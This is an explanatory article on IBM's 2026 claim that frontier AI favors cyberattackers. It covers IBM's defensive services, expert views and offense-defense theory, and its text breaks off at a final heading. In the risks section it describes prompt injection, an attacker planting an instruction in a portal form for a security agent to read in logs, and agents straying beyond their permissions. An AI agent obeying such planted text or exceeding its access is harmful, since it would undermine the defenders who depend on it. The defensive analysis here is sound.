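# IBM's April 2026 warning that AI favors cyberattackers, and the evidence for it

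## What IBM said in April 2026

IBM is an American technology company that sells mainframe computers, business software and consulting, mostly to large organizations such as banks, telephone companies and governments. Security is part of that business. In a press release of April 15, IBM (2026) warned its customers that attackers had begun to use frontier models against them, and offered two new services in response. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and they can write code and analyze software. Mark Hughes, who runs IBM Consulting's cybersecurity business worldwide, was the spokesman.

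The warning is one paragraph long. IBM said attackers were already using these models "to accelerate every phase of the attack lifecycle", from researching the target to theft or disruption. It said the models could "dramatically lower the time, cost, and expertise" that a sophisticated attack takes, and that security programs built on "fragmented tools and manual processes" were increasingly outmatched. IBM concluded that defense has to become autonomous too, which Hughes summarized as "AI powered offense demands AI powered defense."

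### One intrusion, from start to finish

One example can explain most of the vocabulary in this debate. A furniture wholesaler with a few hundred employees lets shops track their orders through a web portal, which runs on software it bought years ago. Because of a programming mistake, the portal shows a staff page, under certain conditions, to a visitor who has not logged in. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. Such flaws are common and do no harm until somebody works out how to use them. A working method or program for using one is called an exploit.

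The wholesaler's danger depends on who knows about the flaw. If an attacker finds it before the software's maker does, it is a zero-day. No fix exists, so the wholesaler has to rely on its other protections. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it writes and publishes a patch to correct it. The patch protects the wholesaler only after somebody there notices it, checks that it does not break the ordering system, and installs it, perhaps on a Sunday night when no shops are ordering. Security people call this work remediation. The exposure window is the period in which an exploit exists and the portal is still unprotected.

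The staff page by itself is of little use to an attacker. But it might reveal the name of a maintenance account that has a weak password and access to far more of the network than it needs, including the server with the customers' payment records. None of these weaknesses looks alarming on a list, but together they form an attack path, a sequence of weaknesses that leads from an entry point to something valuable. Specialists call assembling such a path "chaining", and doing it by hand takes patience and a good deal of knowledge.

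In a traditional intrusion, a person decides on every move, even when they ask an AI model for help with one, such as writing a convincing email to the wholesaler's bookkeeper. In an agentic attack, AI agents, which are models that can run programs and act on the results, choose and carry out many of the steps themselves. IBM's warning covers both. The sentence about accelerating "every phase" would be true of attackers who only use AI as an assistant, but a few lines later IBM writes of "agentic adversaries", a much stronger claim, without noting the change.

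If IBM's claims hold, attacks would take less time to prepare, so an exploit might reach the wholesaler before Sunday night. They would also cost less, making a furniture wholesaler worth attacking when previously the proceeds would not have covered a specialist's week of work. And they would require less expertise, so the attacker would not need to know how to build an attack path. Fragmented tools would add to the risk if, for example, one team at the wholesaler scanned the portal for flaws, another managed accounts and a third looked after the payment server, because each team would see only its own weakness and miss the path connecting them. IBM argues that large companies are especially exposed in this way because their computer systems are sprawling and hard to describe completely, which gives a frontier model "ideal conditions" for finding weaknesses and joining them up.

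### The assessment is a service

The new IBM "assessment" of the threat from frontier models, mentioned in reports of the April announcement, is a consulting service. A company hires IBM Consulting to examine its systems and policies for weak points and advise on what to fix first. Security Boulevard's *New IBM Security Services Aim to Counter Risks of Frontier AI Models*, a trade press report from the week of the launch, correctly describes it as a service. IBM did not publish a judgment of how dangerous the models are, with supporting evidence. The consultants' findings in each engagement concern one customer and are not evidence about attacks in general.

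The release contains no other evidence. IBM named no attack, victim, group of attackers or AI model that attackers had used. Apart from dates, the only figure is the "more than 175 countries" in which IBM has clients. The two opening paragraphs are also in some tension, since attackers "begin weaponizing" frontier models in the first but are already using them in every phase of an attack in the second. Both could be true of different attackers, but the release doesn't show how common the practice was in April 2026.

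In February, IBM had published its own attack data from X-Force, its threat intelligence and incident response team. The data covered incidents from 2025, so it could not show how attackers were using the models available in spring 2026.

In a shorter version of the warning, AI tools "scan systems, find weaknesses and simulate attacks". That wording is not IBM's. IBM's release describes models that identify weaknesses but does not mention simulation. SecurityBrief UK (2026) used fairly similar wording on April 16, when it reported growing industry concern that attackers can use newer AI systems to spot weak points, prepare an intrusion faster and "automate parts of the attack cycle". "Parts" is much milder than IBM's "every phase". Simulated attacks appear in an IBM text only in May, when IBM staff writer Sascha Brodsky listed them among the ways security-focused models can help researchers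 on the defenders' side. A simulated attack is a rehearsal that a company runs against its own systems to see what would break. The short version is best treated as a press paraphrase, and a confusing one, because it mixes the defenders' work with the attackers'.

### The weeks around the launch

The central idea of IBM's warning, that attackers were about to pull ahead of defenders, was already in circulation three weeks earlier. On March 26, a configuration error at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, exposed unpublished documents, including a draft blog post about a new model. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity* (2026), Anthropic's staff described in the draft a coming wave of models able to exploit vulnerabilities in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

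Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a program that gave selected organizations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software first. Security Boulevard lists eleven partners, which include Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation but not IBM, and mentions more than 40 other organizations.

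Two days later Rob Thomas, who heads IBM's software business, responded with an essay, *Open Source, After Mythos* (Thomas, 2026). He accepted that the capabilities were striking and the risks real, but objected to the secrecy. He argued that once a technology becomes infrastructure, security improves "more often through scrutiny than through concealment", as open-source software had shown, and that a few companies should not be the only ones to understand such models. He did not address the obvious objection that opening a model to more defenders also opens it to more attackers. Thomas also wrote that openness shifts profit away from whoever owns the base technology and toward those who know best how to apply it. IBM would benefit from that shift because it owns the open-source company Red Hat and does not compete in building the largest models.

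On April 14, the day before IBM's launch, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can examine compiled software without the original source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) limited the model at first to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. OpenAI said that attackers use AI and that the risk was "already here and accelerating". But it described attackers as "experimenting with novel AI-driven approaches", and it judged the safeguards on its existing models sufficient for broad release. This is a more modest threat than the one IBM described, in which attackers use AI to speed up every phase of their work, although OpenAI sells the models and so has its own reasons to sound calm.

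Because of the restrictions, attackers in mid-April had no regular access to the two models that had caused the excitement, which were available to approved defenders. If attackers were "already using frontier AI models", as IBM said, they were presumably using the ones on general sale. It is much less obvious that those models amounted to the "step change in offensive capability" that IBM described in its next sentence. IBM did not say which models it meant.

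(The restrictions have since changed shape. In October 2026 Anthropic opened three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals, covering newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.1, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.)

### IBM's own people

In April Hughes described "a new category of enterprise threat", but seven weeks earlier he had emphasized what hadn't changed. When IBM (2026) published the X-Force findings on February 25, he said, "Attackers aren't reinventing playbooks, they're speeding them up with AI". He said the core issue was "the same": businesses had more software vulnerabilities than they could handle. IBM's advice in that release focuses on routine failings, such as missing login checks and badly configured access rights.

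The two statements can be partly reconciled. Suppose the wholesaler needs five days to test and install a patch. An attack that takes three weeks to prepare will usually fail, but the same attack prepared in one day will succeed. The wholesaler's routine no longer works, even though the attacker's methods are the same. If this is what Hughes meant by a new category, the claim depends on how fast attackers and defenders are, which has to be measured.

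Mythos appeared in between, and an article in IBM Think, the company's online magazine, quoted two IBM experts on it. The article, which asapdba reposted on April 11 as *Anthropic's most powerful AI raises the stakes for cybersecurity* (2026), quotes Dave McGinnis, who runs IBM's managed security services. "This is a step change," he said. He was impressed by the model's ability to chain minor flaws into an attack that reaches its target, and to analyze compiled programs without their source code. His example was an old Windows 3.11 machine that everybody ignores because it still works, and whose owner has no source code and no idea how to repair it. An AI model might be able to repair it, but McGinnis warned that "if I can fix it, I can exploit it."

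McGinnis thought Anthropic was right to hold the model back, which puts him at odds with Rob Thomas. He expected other laboratories to have something comparable within months, so defenders had a short head start and should use it. His "step change" therefore described a model that attackers did not yet have. Four days after the repost, IBM's release applied the same phrase to models that attackers were already using. IBM may simply have borrowed a handy phrase, but a warning about the near future had become a claim about the present, with no new evidence in between.

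The other expert was Kush Varshney, an IBM Fellow who leads research on trustworthy AI at the Thomas J. Watson Research Center. "I don't think we've entered some new era," he said. This doesn't quite contradict McGinnis, because Varshney was talking about the course of AI as a whole and McGinnis about the workload of security teams. According to the article, neither of them saw Mythos as a fundamental break in AI's development. Varshney said existing safety benchmarks could still measure something useful in a model like Mythos, which had not outgrown existing evaluation methods, at least so far. He also complained that "when you don't have transparency, you don't know," since Anthropic had not published a technical paper on how it built the model.

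Others at IBM were asking how much of the news was real. Matt Kosinski, host of the company's security podcast, discussed this with three guests in the episode *Claude Mythos: Marketing hype or the end of cybersecurity?*

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, sounded calmer than the managers who sell its security services, as the researcher did. In a June interview on the podcast Masters of Scale, *IBM's $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*, he said that in IBM's own use Mythos had found nothing that other models could not find. Experts could already do the same work with older models, he said, but Mythos made it easy enough for "somebody with average skills". He described attacks on computer systems as "not really brand new", only faster, and said that perhaps a couple of dozen states would now be capable of the most serious ones, up from three or four.

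If Krishna is right that skilled people could get the same results from models on general sale, then skilled attackers had the means in April, which makes IBM's statement about present use more plausible. But the "step change" would then be smaller, because more people could mount a serious attack while the best attackers would gain much less. Of IBM's three claims about time, cost and expertise, Krishna's account gives the most support to the one about expertise. However, he was speaking from IBM's experience of looking for flaws in order to fix them, and finding a flaw is only part of an intrusion.

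In May, Hughes told Brodsky that exploiting a published vulnerability had taken 23 days on average a year earlier, and that with some frontier models the figure was down to nine hours. Brodsky's article cites no dataset for either number. The two may not measure the same thing, since 23 days is an average over published vulnerabilities and nine hours sounds like what a good model can achieve. A drop that large in typical attacks would strongly support IBM's warning, but a drop in what is technically possible would support it less, because attackers do not exploit every flaw as soon as they can.

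IBM has continued to issue the warning alongside product announcements. On May 19 IBM (2026) announced an expanded security portfolio and its membership of Project Glasswing. On June 22 IBM (2026) joined a partner program run by OpenAI and launched a service that uses OpenAI's models to look for flaws in customers' software. Krishna said of Project Lightwell, a $5 billion IBM effort to repair open-source software, that "it's not altruistic" and that IBM would charge a fair price. IBM profits when customers believe the warning, so its repeating the warning adds nothing to the evidence. That doesn't make the warning false, since a company that expected such attacks would sensibly build and sell defenses.

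IBM's emphasis did shift over the year, from the attackers to the slowness of repair. Jamie Thomas, IBM's enterprise security executive, wrote in IBM's *Putting frontier AI to work to strengthen defenses* that the biggest risk was no longer whether anyone would find the vulnerabilities but how quickly organizations could respond. By November Hughes was saying much the same. In an email interview with The Next Web, which Constantin (2026) published as *IBM Consulting's cyber chief*, he said that AI had made vulnerabilities "incredibly easy" to find, for defenders as much as for attackers, but that fixing them still took engineers who knew the system and time to test the change. He also said that AI was helping attackers automate large parts of an attack, but added a qualification missing from the April release: "We're not at a point where every attack is autonomous or even AI-driven". He expected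 the trend to accelerate in the coming year.

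## The services IBM launched and how they are meant to work

In April, IBM launched two services for the period when attackers can find a flaw that a company has not yet repaired. One is an assessment by consultants. The other, Autonomous Security, is a set of AI agents that run parts of a company's defenses from day to day.

### The assessment

Judging by the results IBM promised, its consultants need to see at least the customer's software, network and user accounts, its security policies, and the AI systems it uses, though IBM published no list. IBM promised to identify security gaps (a server that nobody monitors, say), policy weaknesses (say, no deadline for installing urgent patches), and "AI-specific exposures", a phrase it did not define. A chatbot that can look up any customer's orders would presumably count as one. The consultants then trace the attack paths that these weaknesses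 make possible.

The customer gets a ranked list of fixes. Where no patch exists, the list includes interim safeguards that make a flaw harder to reach or less useful to an attacker. The consultants also point out where more automation would speed up detection and response. IBM launched an automation service on the same day, so this advice will sometimes lead customers to buy that service too.

Companies could already buy most of what IBM is offering. If IBM is right about frontier models, the ranking of security flaws should change. A consultant in 2023 might reasonably have ranked a chain of three minor flaws near the bottom, because few attackers would have had the patience to use it. If a model can assemble that chain in an afternoon, it belongs near the top. IBM did not explain how its consultants adjust the ranking or measure a company's readiness, and its announcement did not include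 a price or duration.

### Autonomous Security and ATOM

A large company usually owns many security products from different makers. IBM's agents work through these products instead of replacing them. In a product brief for ATOM, the oldest part of the system, IBM lists compatible products from Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike, and offers to build more agents for legacy systems.

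The agents first collect what these products record. They compare known flaws with the programs that are running, because a flaw in a program that nobody can reach matters much less, and they work out how an attacker could get from one weakness to the next. They correct weak settings and apply the company's security policies across its tools, for instance by closing an account that should have expired. Meanwhile they watch for activity that departs from the usual pattern. When something looks like an attack, they contain it, usually by cutting off a device or an account, which stops the attack from spreading but leaves the flaw in place. The agents also send their findings to the systems in which the company tracks risk and compliance. IDM could not independently confirm this last capability, according to its trade report *Agentic threats prompt IBM enterprise defence rethink*.

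On its current product page, IBM divides the work among three sets of agents. The Autonomous Risk Governance Orchestrator (ARGO) tracks where the customer is most at risk overall. Autonomous Defense Agents (ADA) tighten settings on applications, accounts, data and networks. The Autonomous Threat Operations Machine (ATOM) hunts for attacks, investigates them and responds. IBM describes the three as one continuous loop, and their roles overlap, since it says both ADA and ATOM investigate suspicious activity.

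IBM (2025) introduced ATOM on April 28, 2025, a year before the service it now belongs to. IBM presented it as the system behind its managed threat detection service, in which IBM's staff monitor customers' systems. When a security product raises an alert, ATOM's agents add context, judge the risk, plan and carry out an investigation, and take steps to fix the problem. A companion agent uses more than 100 sources to predict which attacks a particular industry should expect. NAND Research, an analyst firm, understood IBM to be offering help for human analysts rather than a replacement for them.

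IBM was already promising "minimal human intervention" in 2025. Hughes's reasons then were that stealthy, persistent attacks were slowing detection and that security staff were scarce. In its 2026 announcement, IBM used the same phrase but gave frontier models as the reason and did not mention ATOM by name, which makes it hard to tell how much of Autonomous Security was new.

### One flaw, followed through both services

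As a hypothetical case, suppose news of the flaw in the furniture wholesaler's order portal gets out before the software's maker has a patch. The wholesaler is small for an IBM customer, but it has the kind of problems the services are meant to address.

During the assessment, the consultants find the exposed staff page, the maintenance account with the weak password, and the open connection to the payment server. Three teams knew about these weaknesses separately. The consultants put them on one attack path and rank the fixes. The first is to change the password and remove the account's access to the payment server, which takes an hour and breaks the path without a patch. The second is to add a rule to the filter in front of the portal that rejects outside requests for the staff page. Security people call this a virtual patch because it blocks the use of a flaw without correcting it. The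 third is to prepare to test the real patch as soon as the maker publishes it.

Suppose the wholesaler also buys Autonomous Security. A few weeks later, during stocktaking, an employee restores the maintenance account's old access to finish a job and forgets to remove it. An ADA agent detects that the account no longer matches the company's policy and withdraws the access. If an attacker gets in before the agent acts, ATOM might detect the maintenance account logging in at three in the morning and requesting payment records, which the account has never done before. ATOM checks where the login came from, what else the account has touched and whether anyone scheduled maintenance. Then it disables the account and disconnects the payment server from the portal. ARGO records that somebody has tried the path and moves the portal up the list of risks.

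The agents have given the wholesaler time until the patch arrives, but they haven't repaired the portal. Somebody still has to install the patch and check whether the shops can place orders on Monday. The agents may also be wrong about the login, which could have come from a contractor who prefers to work at night.

### What IBM added from May to October

Most of IBM's later additions deal with repair, which the April services left largely to the customer. IBM's May 19 portfolio included Concert, which combines information from applications, servers and networks so that a company can find and fix flaws from one place. An extension, Concert Secure Coder, looks for flaws as a programmer writes code and generates corrections.

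Later in May, Red Hat and IBM announced Project Lightwell and committed $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers to it. The project deals with open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, and which companies build into their own programs as components. A component's maintainers usually fix flaws in its latest version. But a bank may be running a version from four years ago, and upgrading could break the programs that depend on it. Some regulated businesses can't upgrade because their systems are locked to a certified version. Red Hat describes the remaining choices as unattractive: a company can write its own fix and maintain a private copy of the component forever, or accept the risk.

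Lightwell backports repairs, which means rewriting them to fit older versions of the software. AI models and engineers find and test the fixes, and customers subscribe to receive them. Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorganChase and Visa were among the early adopters. When the commercial service opened on July 8, IBM (2026) said that the service offered more than 6,500 repaired components and that the company expected the number to grow to millions. Red Hat had said in May that IBM alone used more than 62,000 open-source packages, so the first catalog was small compared with what a large company runs, though the two counts may treat versions differently.

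A second, more restricted subscription, at first only for financial institutions, lets members report a flaw and ask for a fix under embargo, before the details become public. IBM and Red Hat also send their repairs back to the open-source projects, and Linuxiac's *IBM and Red Hat Launch $5B Open Source Security Project* reports that they don't intend to replace the maintainers. Sharing the repairs helps everybody else who uses the component, but attackers can compare the repaired code with the old code to find the flaw, then use it against companies that haven't yet installed the repair.

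The June partnership with OpenAI, called the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, focused on finding flaws in customers' own programs. The service IBM launched with it uses OpenAI's models to read application code, pick out the parts most likely to contain flaws and check whether an attacker could exploit those flaws. IBM limits the models to the customer's environment, where they can read the code but not change it, and may run programs only within set bounds. A customer can start with a few important applications and later move to continuous checks.

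By October IBM also had a program called AI Cyber Resilience. *IBM launches X-Force Advanced Proactive Security to put frontier AI to work* (Sims, 2026) describes it in one line as helping clients assess their risk and plan remediation, which is close to what the April assessment already offered. At an October 13 briefing, IBM Japan presented Concert for managing flaws, Lightwell for open-source components, and three autonomous agents for defense, according to TECH+'s *日本IBMが提示する、AI時代のサイバー防御* (2026).

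### How much the agents decide

On October 19, Sims announced X-Force Advanced Proactive Security, a penetration testing service in which testers try to break into a company's systems with its permission. Frontier models help them research the target, map what an outsider can reach, write exploits and draft the report. A human expert chooses the model for each task, directs the important steps and checks the output when the stakes are high. Tests of external networks and low-risk web applications run automatically on a schedule the client sets, but X-Force testers set the rules and review anything the system escalates before the client sees it.

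In April IBM promised that its agents would contain threats "with minimal human intervention". Six months later Sims wrote that the answer was "neither to wait nor to hand control to a model", and that agents without strong controls bring unnecessary risk. The two statements are compatible because the announcements are about different jobs. An intruder who is copying payment records has to be stopped immediately, while a penetration test can be delayed until an expert is available.

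IBM stresses human judgment most where there is time for it, which is not always where mistakes do the most damage. A false finding in a test wastes about an hour of an analyst's time, while wrongly disconnecting a payment server can lose a day's sales.

IBM's current description of Autonomous Security is also more careful than the April announcement. It says the agents "recommend or execute predefined response actions", such as isolating a device, blocking a connection or suspending an account. This wording means that people decide in advance what the agents may do, and it leaves room for a person to approve each action. One expert quoted in IBM's *From risk to resilience* says autonomy should be "a dial" that a company turns up or down for each use. IBM's *How agentic AI enables an autonomous SOC with minimal human involvement* acknowledges that most security teams have rules requiring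 a degree of certainty before anyone acts. (A SOC is a security operations center, the team that watches for attacks.) So "minimal human intervention" probably describes the highest setting on that dial, and IBM has not said which settings its customers actually use.

### What can go wrong

False alarms, such as flagging a contractor who logs in at three in the morning, are a bigger problem than they look because real attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity. Suppose a wholesaler has 2,000 logins a day and one real intrusion a year. An agent that wrongly flags one harmless login in a thousand still raises two false alarms a day, or about 730 a year, to catch a single intruder. If it disables an account each time, the staff will soon demand that somebody switch it off. If it only asks for a second proof of identity, most people will barely notice. IBM includes mild responses of this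 kind in its list, and says that agents in factories and hospitals should respect the limits of equipment that cannot easily go offline. It is still hard to choose between a mild response and a drastic one when the alarm might be real.

Attackers can also manipulate what the agents read. A security agent works from logs, emails and web requests, and outsiders write some of that text. An attacker could type an instruction into a form on the portal, such as to ignore a certain address, hoping that an agent will later read it in a log and obey it. This is prompt injection, a trick that makes a language model treat data as a command. A cruder method is to make the payment server look compromised so that the agent shuts it down.

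TechInformed, a trade publication, takes prompt injection and several related dangers from a list compiled by OWASP, a nonprofit organization for software security. Two others on the list, excessive autonomy and cascading failures, apply directly to IBM's design. ARGO, ADA and ATOM pass their conclusions to one another, so if one agent wrongly classifies an account as hostile, the next can base its decision on that error. A human team makes this sort of mistake too, but more slowly and with more chances for someone to question it.

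To act across a company's whole security system, the agents need permission to change accounts, network rules and servers, which an intruder would also want. Connecting separate tools through one set of agents can help defenders see a whole attack path, but it can also create a new path through the agents. On October 27, IBM (2026) warned that an agent with a long-lived credential (a password or digital key) and too many permissions can endanger systems if somebody compromises it or it strays from its task. IBM's remedy is to extend Vault, a product that stores and issues credentials, so that each agent gets a registered owner, short-lived keys and only the access its job requires. The company using the agents can withdraw access immediately when an agent tries something unauthorized.

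That announcement covered AI agents in general, and IBM did not say whether its own security agents work under these controls. THE Journal's *IBM Adds New AI-Powered Cybersecurity Tools* reports that analysts expect companies to face growing pressure to show that such tools are transparent, auditable and hard to manipulate.

### Results so far

Nearly everything known about these services comes from IBM's descriptions of what they are supposed to do. There seems to be no public trial in which testers attacked the same system with and without the agents running, and no published comparison of breaches at customers and at similar companies that don't use the service. Either would help show whether the services work.

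The closest thing to a measured result comes from Credicorp, a Peruvian financial group with banks, insurers and health businesses. In July 2026, IBM's *Coordinating security across diverse, multi-industry operations* reported that automation had cut the group's non-actionable alerts by about 85%. These alerts need no response but waste a lot of analysts' time. Fernando Madureira, the group's chief security officer, said that analysis and response now took minutes instead of days.

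An 85% cut would greatly reduce a security team's workload if it holds up, but IBM gave no figure for missed attacks. A system can reduce useless alerts by recognizing them correctly, or by discarding more alerts of every kind, including a few that matter. Credicorp was also moving its scattered security teams into one center and adopting Google's security platform, so the agents' share of the improvement is unclear. About a quarter of the companies in the program had joined, and the group was still establishing a baseline for measuring progress. IBM presents the case on its Autonomous Security product page, although the case study never mentions that service.

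The same product page cites an August 2026 vendor assessment by the market research company IDC, without giving IBM's rating. IDC compares suppliers' capabilities, strategies and market shares. A good rating would help customers choose a supplier, but it wouldn't measure how many attacks the product stops. Lightwell's 6,500 repaired components are more tangible, since customers can inspect and install them. But that figure counts what IBM and Red Hat produced, and is little guide to how quickly customers installed the repairs or whether the repairs stopped any attacks.

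### The rush to sell AI defense

Security Point Break's trade article *IBM Joins Stampede to Sell AI-speed Cyber Defense* argues that IBM deliberately timed the launch to closely follow Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements. It finds little that was entirely new in the launch and treats it mainly as a sign of where a roughly $220 billion market was going. CrowdStrike had recently introduced its own agent-based detection service, and TechInformed also lists Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks as competitors with security agents. Both articles say IBM differs from its competitors in its consulting and its willingness to work with other companies' products.

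The criticism about novelty is fair, because IBM had already been selling ATOM, with agents that investigate and respond, for a year. But that also makes it less likely that IBM put a product together in a week to profit from Mythos. More likely, IBM added to an existing product and saw a very good opportunity to advertise it.

IBM bases its case for the services on the period before a patch exists. Hughes told IBM's magazine in May that it "won't be simply a question of waiting for a patch to appear", and that companies would have to make their existing controls work better and much faster. This is a good argument for quick containment, even if attackers use AI less than IBM says, because defenders have no patch to install against a zero-day. The argument is weaker for buying AI agents in particular, since the most useful single step at the wholesaler was to change a password and restrict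 an account.

Jamie Thomas, IBM's security executive, gives similar advice in her article on strengthening defenses with frontier AI. She recommends verifying every user and device continuously, keeping software current, automating patches and reporting flaws to vendors. A company could start on most of this with products it already owns.

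## What theory says about AI and the balance between attack and defense

IBM's warning depends on AI helping attackers more than defenders. The power of the models isn't enough to show this, because both sides can use them. Scholars use the term "offense-defense balance" for how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent or contain the attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the idea in 1978 to explain when states have reason to fear one another, and security researchers later adopted it.

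The usual way to measure the balance is to compare costs. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes a standard example in which an attacker who must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses faces a balance of 3 to 1. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, by Lohn (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University, mentions other reasonable measures, including the damage attacks do, the influence gained by making threats, and inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. If break-ins become more common but each does less damage, two observers using different measures can disagree about who is winning and both be right. AI could also move the balance toward attackers and still leave defenders ahead.

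### What defenders had to lose

A software maker can read its program's source code, the text its programmers wrote, but an attacker often has only the compiled version, which is meant for machines. Reconstructing what the program does from that version takes a specialist a long time, so keeping the source code secret gave makers some protection. A model that can analyze compiled programs, as IBM's Dave McGinnis said Mythos could, removes part of that protection.

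It is hard to say how much that protection helped. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the research on whether publishing source code helps attackers or defenders more as inconclusive. Open-source projects never kept their code secret. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) uses game theory to argue against relying on secrecy. It concludes that AI would strengthen the argument, whether it brought in more people to hunt for flaws or made flaws more profitable to exploit. But the model ends when somebody finds a flaw, so it leaves out repair.

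Defenders can also know their own systems better than any outsider, because they can record every login and inspect any machine without hiding. In practice, many don't use this advantage. Lohn cites Rob Joyce, who led the US National Security Agency's hacking team and said the team took the time to know a network "better than the people who designed it". AI could help ordinary criminals study networks more thoroughly. Lohn expects defenders to gain less from the same help because they usually understand their systems already. But a company that has lost track of its own servers could easily gain more than its attackers.

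Even with AI, only the people who control a piece of software can remove a flaw from it, and one repair defeats every attacker who depended on that flaw. But defenders have to be more careful than attackers, because a faulty update can cause widespread damage. In 2024, one from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many other industries. An attacker whose program crashes can usually try again, though the crash may alert somebody. So even a model equally good at writing exploits and patches could speed up attacks more than repairs.

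Defenders' last advantage was a shortage of skilled attackers, which kept many badly defended companies safe because nobody had yet tried to attack them. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that vulnerable companies far outnumber the people trained to attack them, partly because the same skills earn a good salary in a legal job. They cite an estimate, from before the current models, that turning a flaw into an exploit took about three weeks.

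This is the advantage AI threatens most directly, even if the AI isn't brilliant. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that attackers can afford to fail repeatedly if each attempt is cheap. If an attempt costs $5 and one in a thousand works, a success costs $5,000 on average, a tenth of the $50,000 a victim might pay to get its files back.

Despite all these advantages, defenders have long complained that they have to protect everything while an attacker needs only one way in. They are partly right. Lohn imagines a strong defensive agent that closes off a million possible lines of attack and a weak offensive agent that thinks of only a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker has an opening. If the defensive agent finds everything the offensive agent finds, there is no opening. An attacker who finds an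 opening may still fail to complete the attack. The furniture wholesaler's attacker needed three weaknesses in a row, and a mistake at any step could have revealed the intrusion.

### Forty-four effects and no single answer

Lohn's paper, published in April 2025, is the broadest attempt to assess how AI affects these advantages. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, added 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict from another group of scholars, and asked how AI might change each one. The resulting list of 44 effects ranges from changes in the amount of code in the world to changes in the chance that a government misreads an intrusion. Seven entries list opposite effects together, such as writing code that is "more or less secure". Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will give attackers or defenders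 the advantage.

AI helps attackers by increasing the number of attempts they can make. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of working, a hundred independent attempts succeed at least once about 10% of the time, and a thousand about 63% of the time. To keep the overall risk the same as attempts increase, defenders have to make each one less likely to succeed. This calculation slightly overstates the attacker's advantage, because more attempts also give defenders more chances to spot the attacker and trace the equipment behind the attack.

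AI also shortens the preparation for an attack. Finding a flaw and working out how a compiled program behaves are slow, so speeding them up matters if they were the bottleneck. Many other steps, such as copying files, already happen at machine speed and won't get much faster. AI also gives attackers more targets, because companies produce more software when models help write it, and they build models into that software, some of which are open to prompt injection.

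In Lohn's account, defenders probably gain most from cheap expertise. The US government's main catalog of security controls runs to almost 500 pages. Much of the work it describes isn't difficult, but a small organization has nobody to do it. An AI agent that set up these controls properly would close many of the holes behind major breaches. Lohn suggests that small organizations could become harder targets than large ones, because they have fewer systems to protect.

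AI can also watch a network all night and investigate alerts that people would have ignored. Defenders have an advantage here because a company can run a large model on its own computers and give it all its data, while an intruder inside the network has to use whatever computing power goes unnoticed or send data out and risk discovery. AI can help fix flaws too, and Lohn thinks testing and installing patches offers more room for improvement than writing them. Further ahead, AI could help programmers write software with a mathematical proof that certain attacks can't work, provided the proof's assumptions hold.

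Lohn judged in 2025 that AI was often too unreliable to work alone. Models have advanced a great deal since, so the scenarios with independent and expert AI now deserve more weight. Such AI would help both attackers and defenders. A model good enough to run an attack without supervision is probably good enough to review a hospital's firewall settings, if the hospital has access to the model and lets it make the changes.

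### When both sides get better at finding flaws

Unlike a list, a simple model can show how the effects combine. Garfinkel and Dafoe, then at Oxford, examined what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in the same contest. They concluded that this growth tends to help attackers at first and defenders later.

They compare defending software to building a wall along a country's border. Half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a whole one, because an invader can walk around it. If both armies are small, extra soldiers help the invader exploit the gaps. If both are very large, the defender can man the whole border, leaving no gaps. In software, the border is the set of flaws. An attacker and a defender who both search a little will mostly find different flaws, which leaves the attacker with plenty of zero-days. If both search almost everywhere, the defender will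 have found nearly everything the attacker finds.

The argument fits in one line of arithmetic, with one addition to cover repair. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds each with probability q and the defender finds each with probability p, independently of each other. The defender fixes a share f of the flaws it finds, before the attacker can use them. The attacker finds N × q flaws on average, and a share f × p of those no longer work. The number of usable flaws is therefore:

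N × q × (1 − f × p)

With f = 1, this is Garfinkel and Dafoe's own model in different notation. The table uses 100 flaws and gives both sides the same ability, as if they had bought the same AI model. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (p = q) | Usable flaws if the defender fixes everything it finds (f = 1) | Usable flaws if the defender fixes 30% (f = 0.3) |
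|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | about 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | about 43 |
| 0.9 | 9 | about 66 |

In the middle column, better tools first hurt the defender and then help, as Garfinkel and Dafoe predict. In the right-hand column they only hurt. When p and q are equal, the number of usable flaws peaks at q = 1 ÷ (2 × f). For a defender who fixes everything, the peak is at q = 0.5. For one who fixes half or less, it is at or beyond q = 1, so the number of usable flaws never falls as discovery improves. Better discovery leaves such a defender with more known flaws that it won't fix and gives the attacker more flaws that work. The scaling argument's prediction that better tools eventually help the defender therefore depends on repair keeping up with discovery, which has to be checked against repair records.

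Nine usable flaws still leave a system unsafe, because an attacker who needs only one will almost certainly have one. Even with perfect repair, each side would have to find more than 99% of the flaws before the attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw fell below half.

The assumption of independence understates the defender's chances, though. Two people searching a program by hand may look in different places, but two copies of the same AI model might well find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favors the defender, and they thought automation could increase it. If both sides found the same flaws and the defender fixed them all, the attacker would have none left to exploit. But if the defender fixed only 30% of the 90 flaws found (f = 0.3), the attacker would still have 63, only slightly fewer than the 66 in the table.

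### What the simple model leaves out

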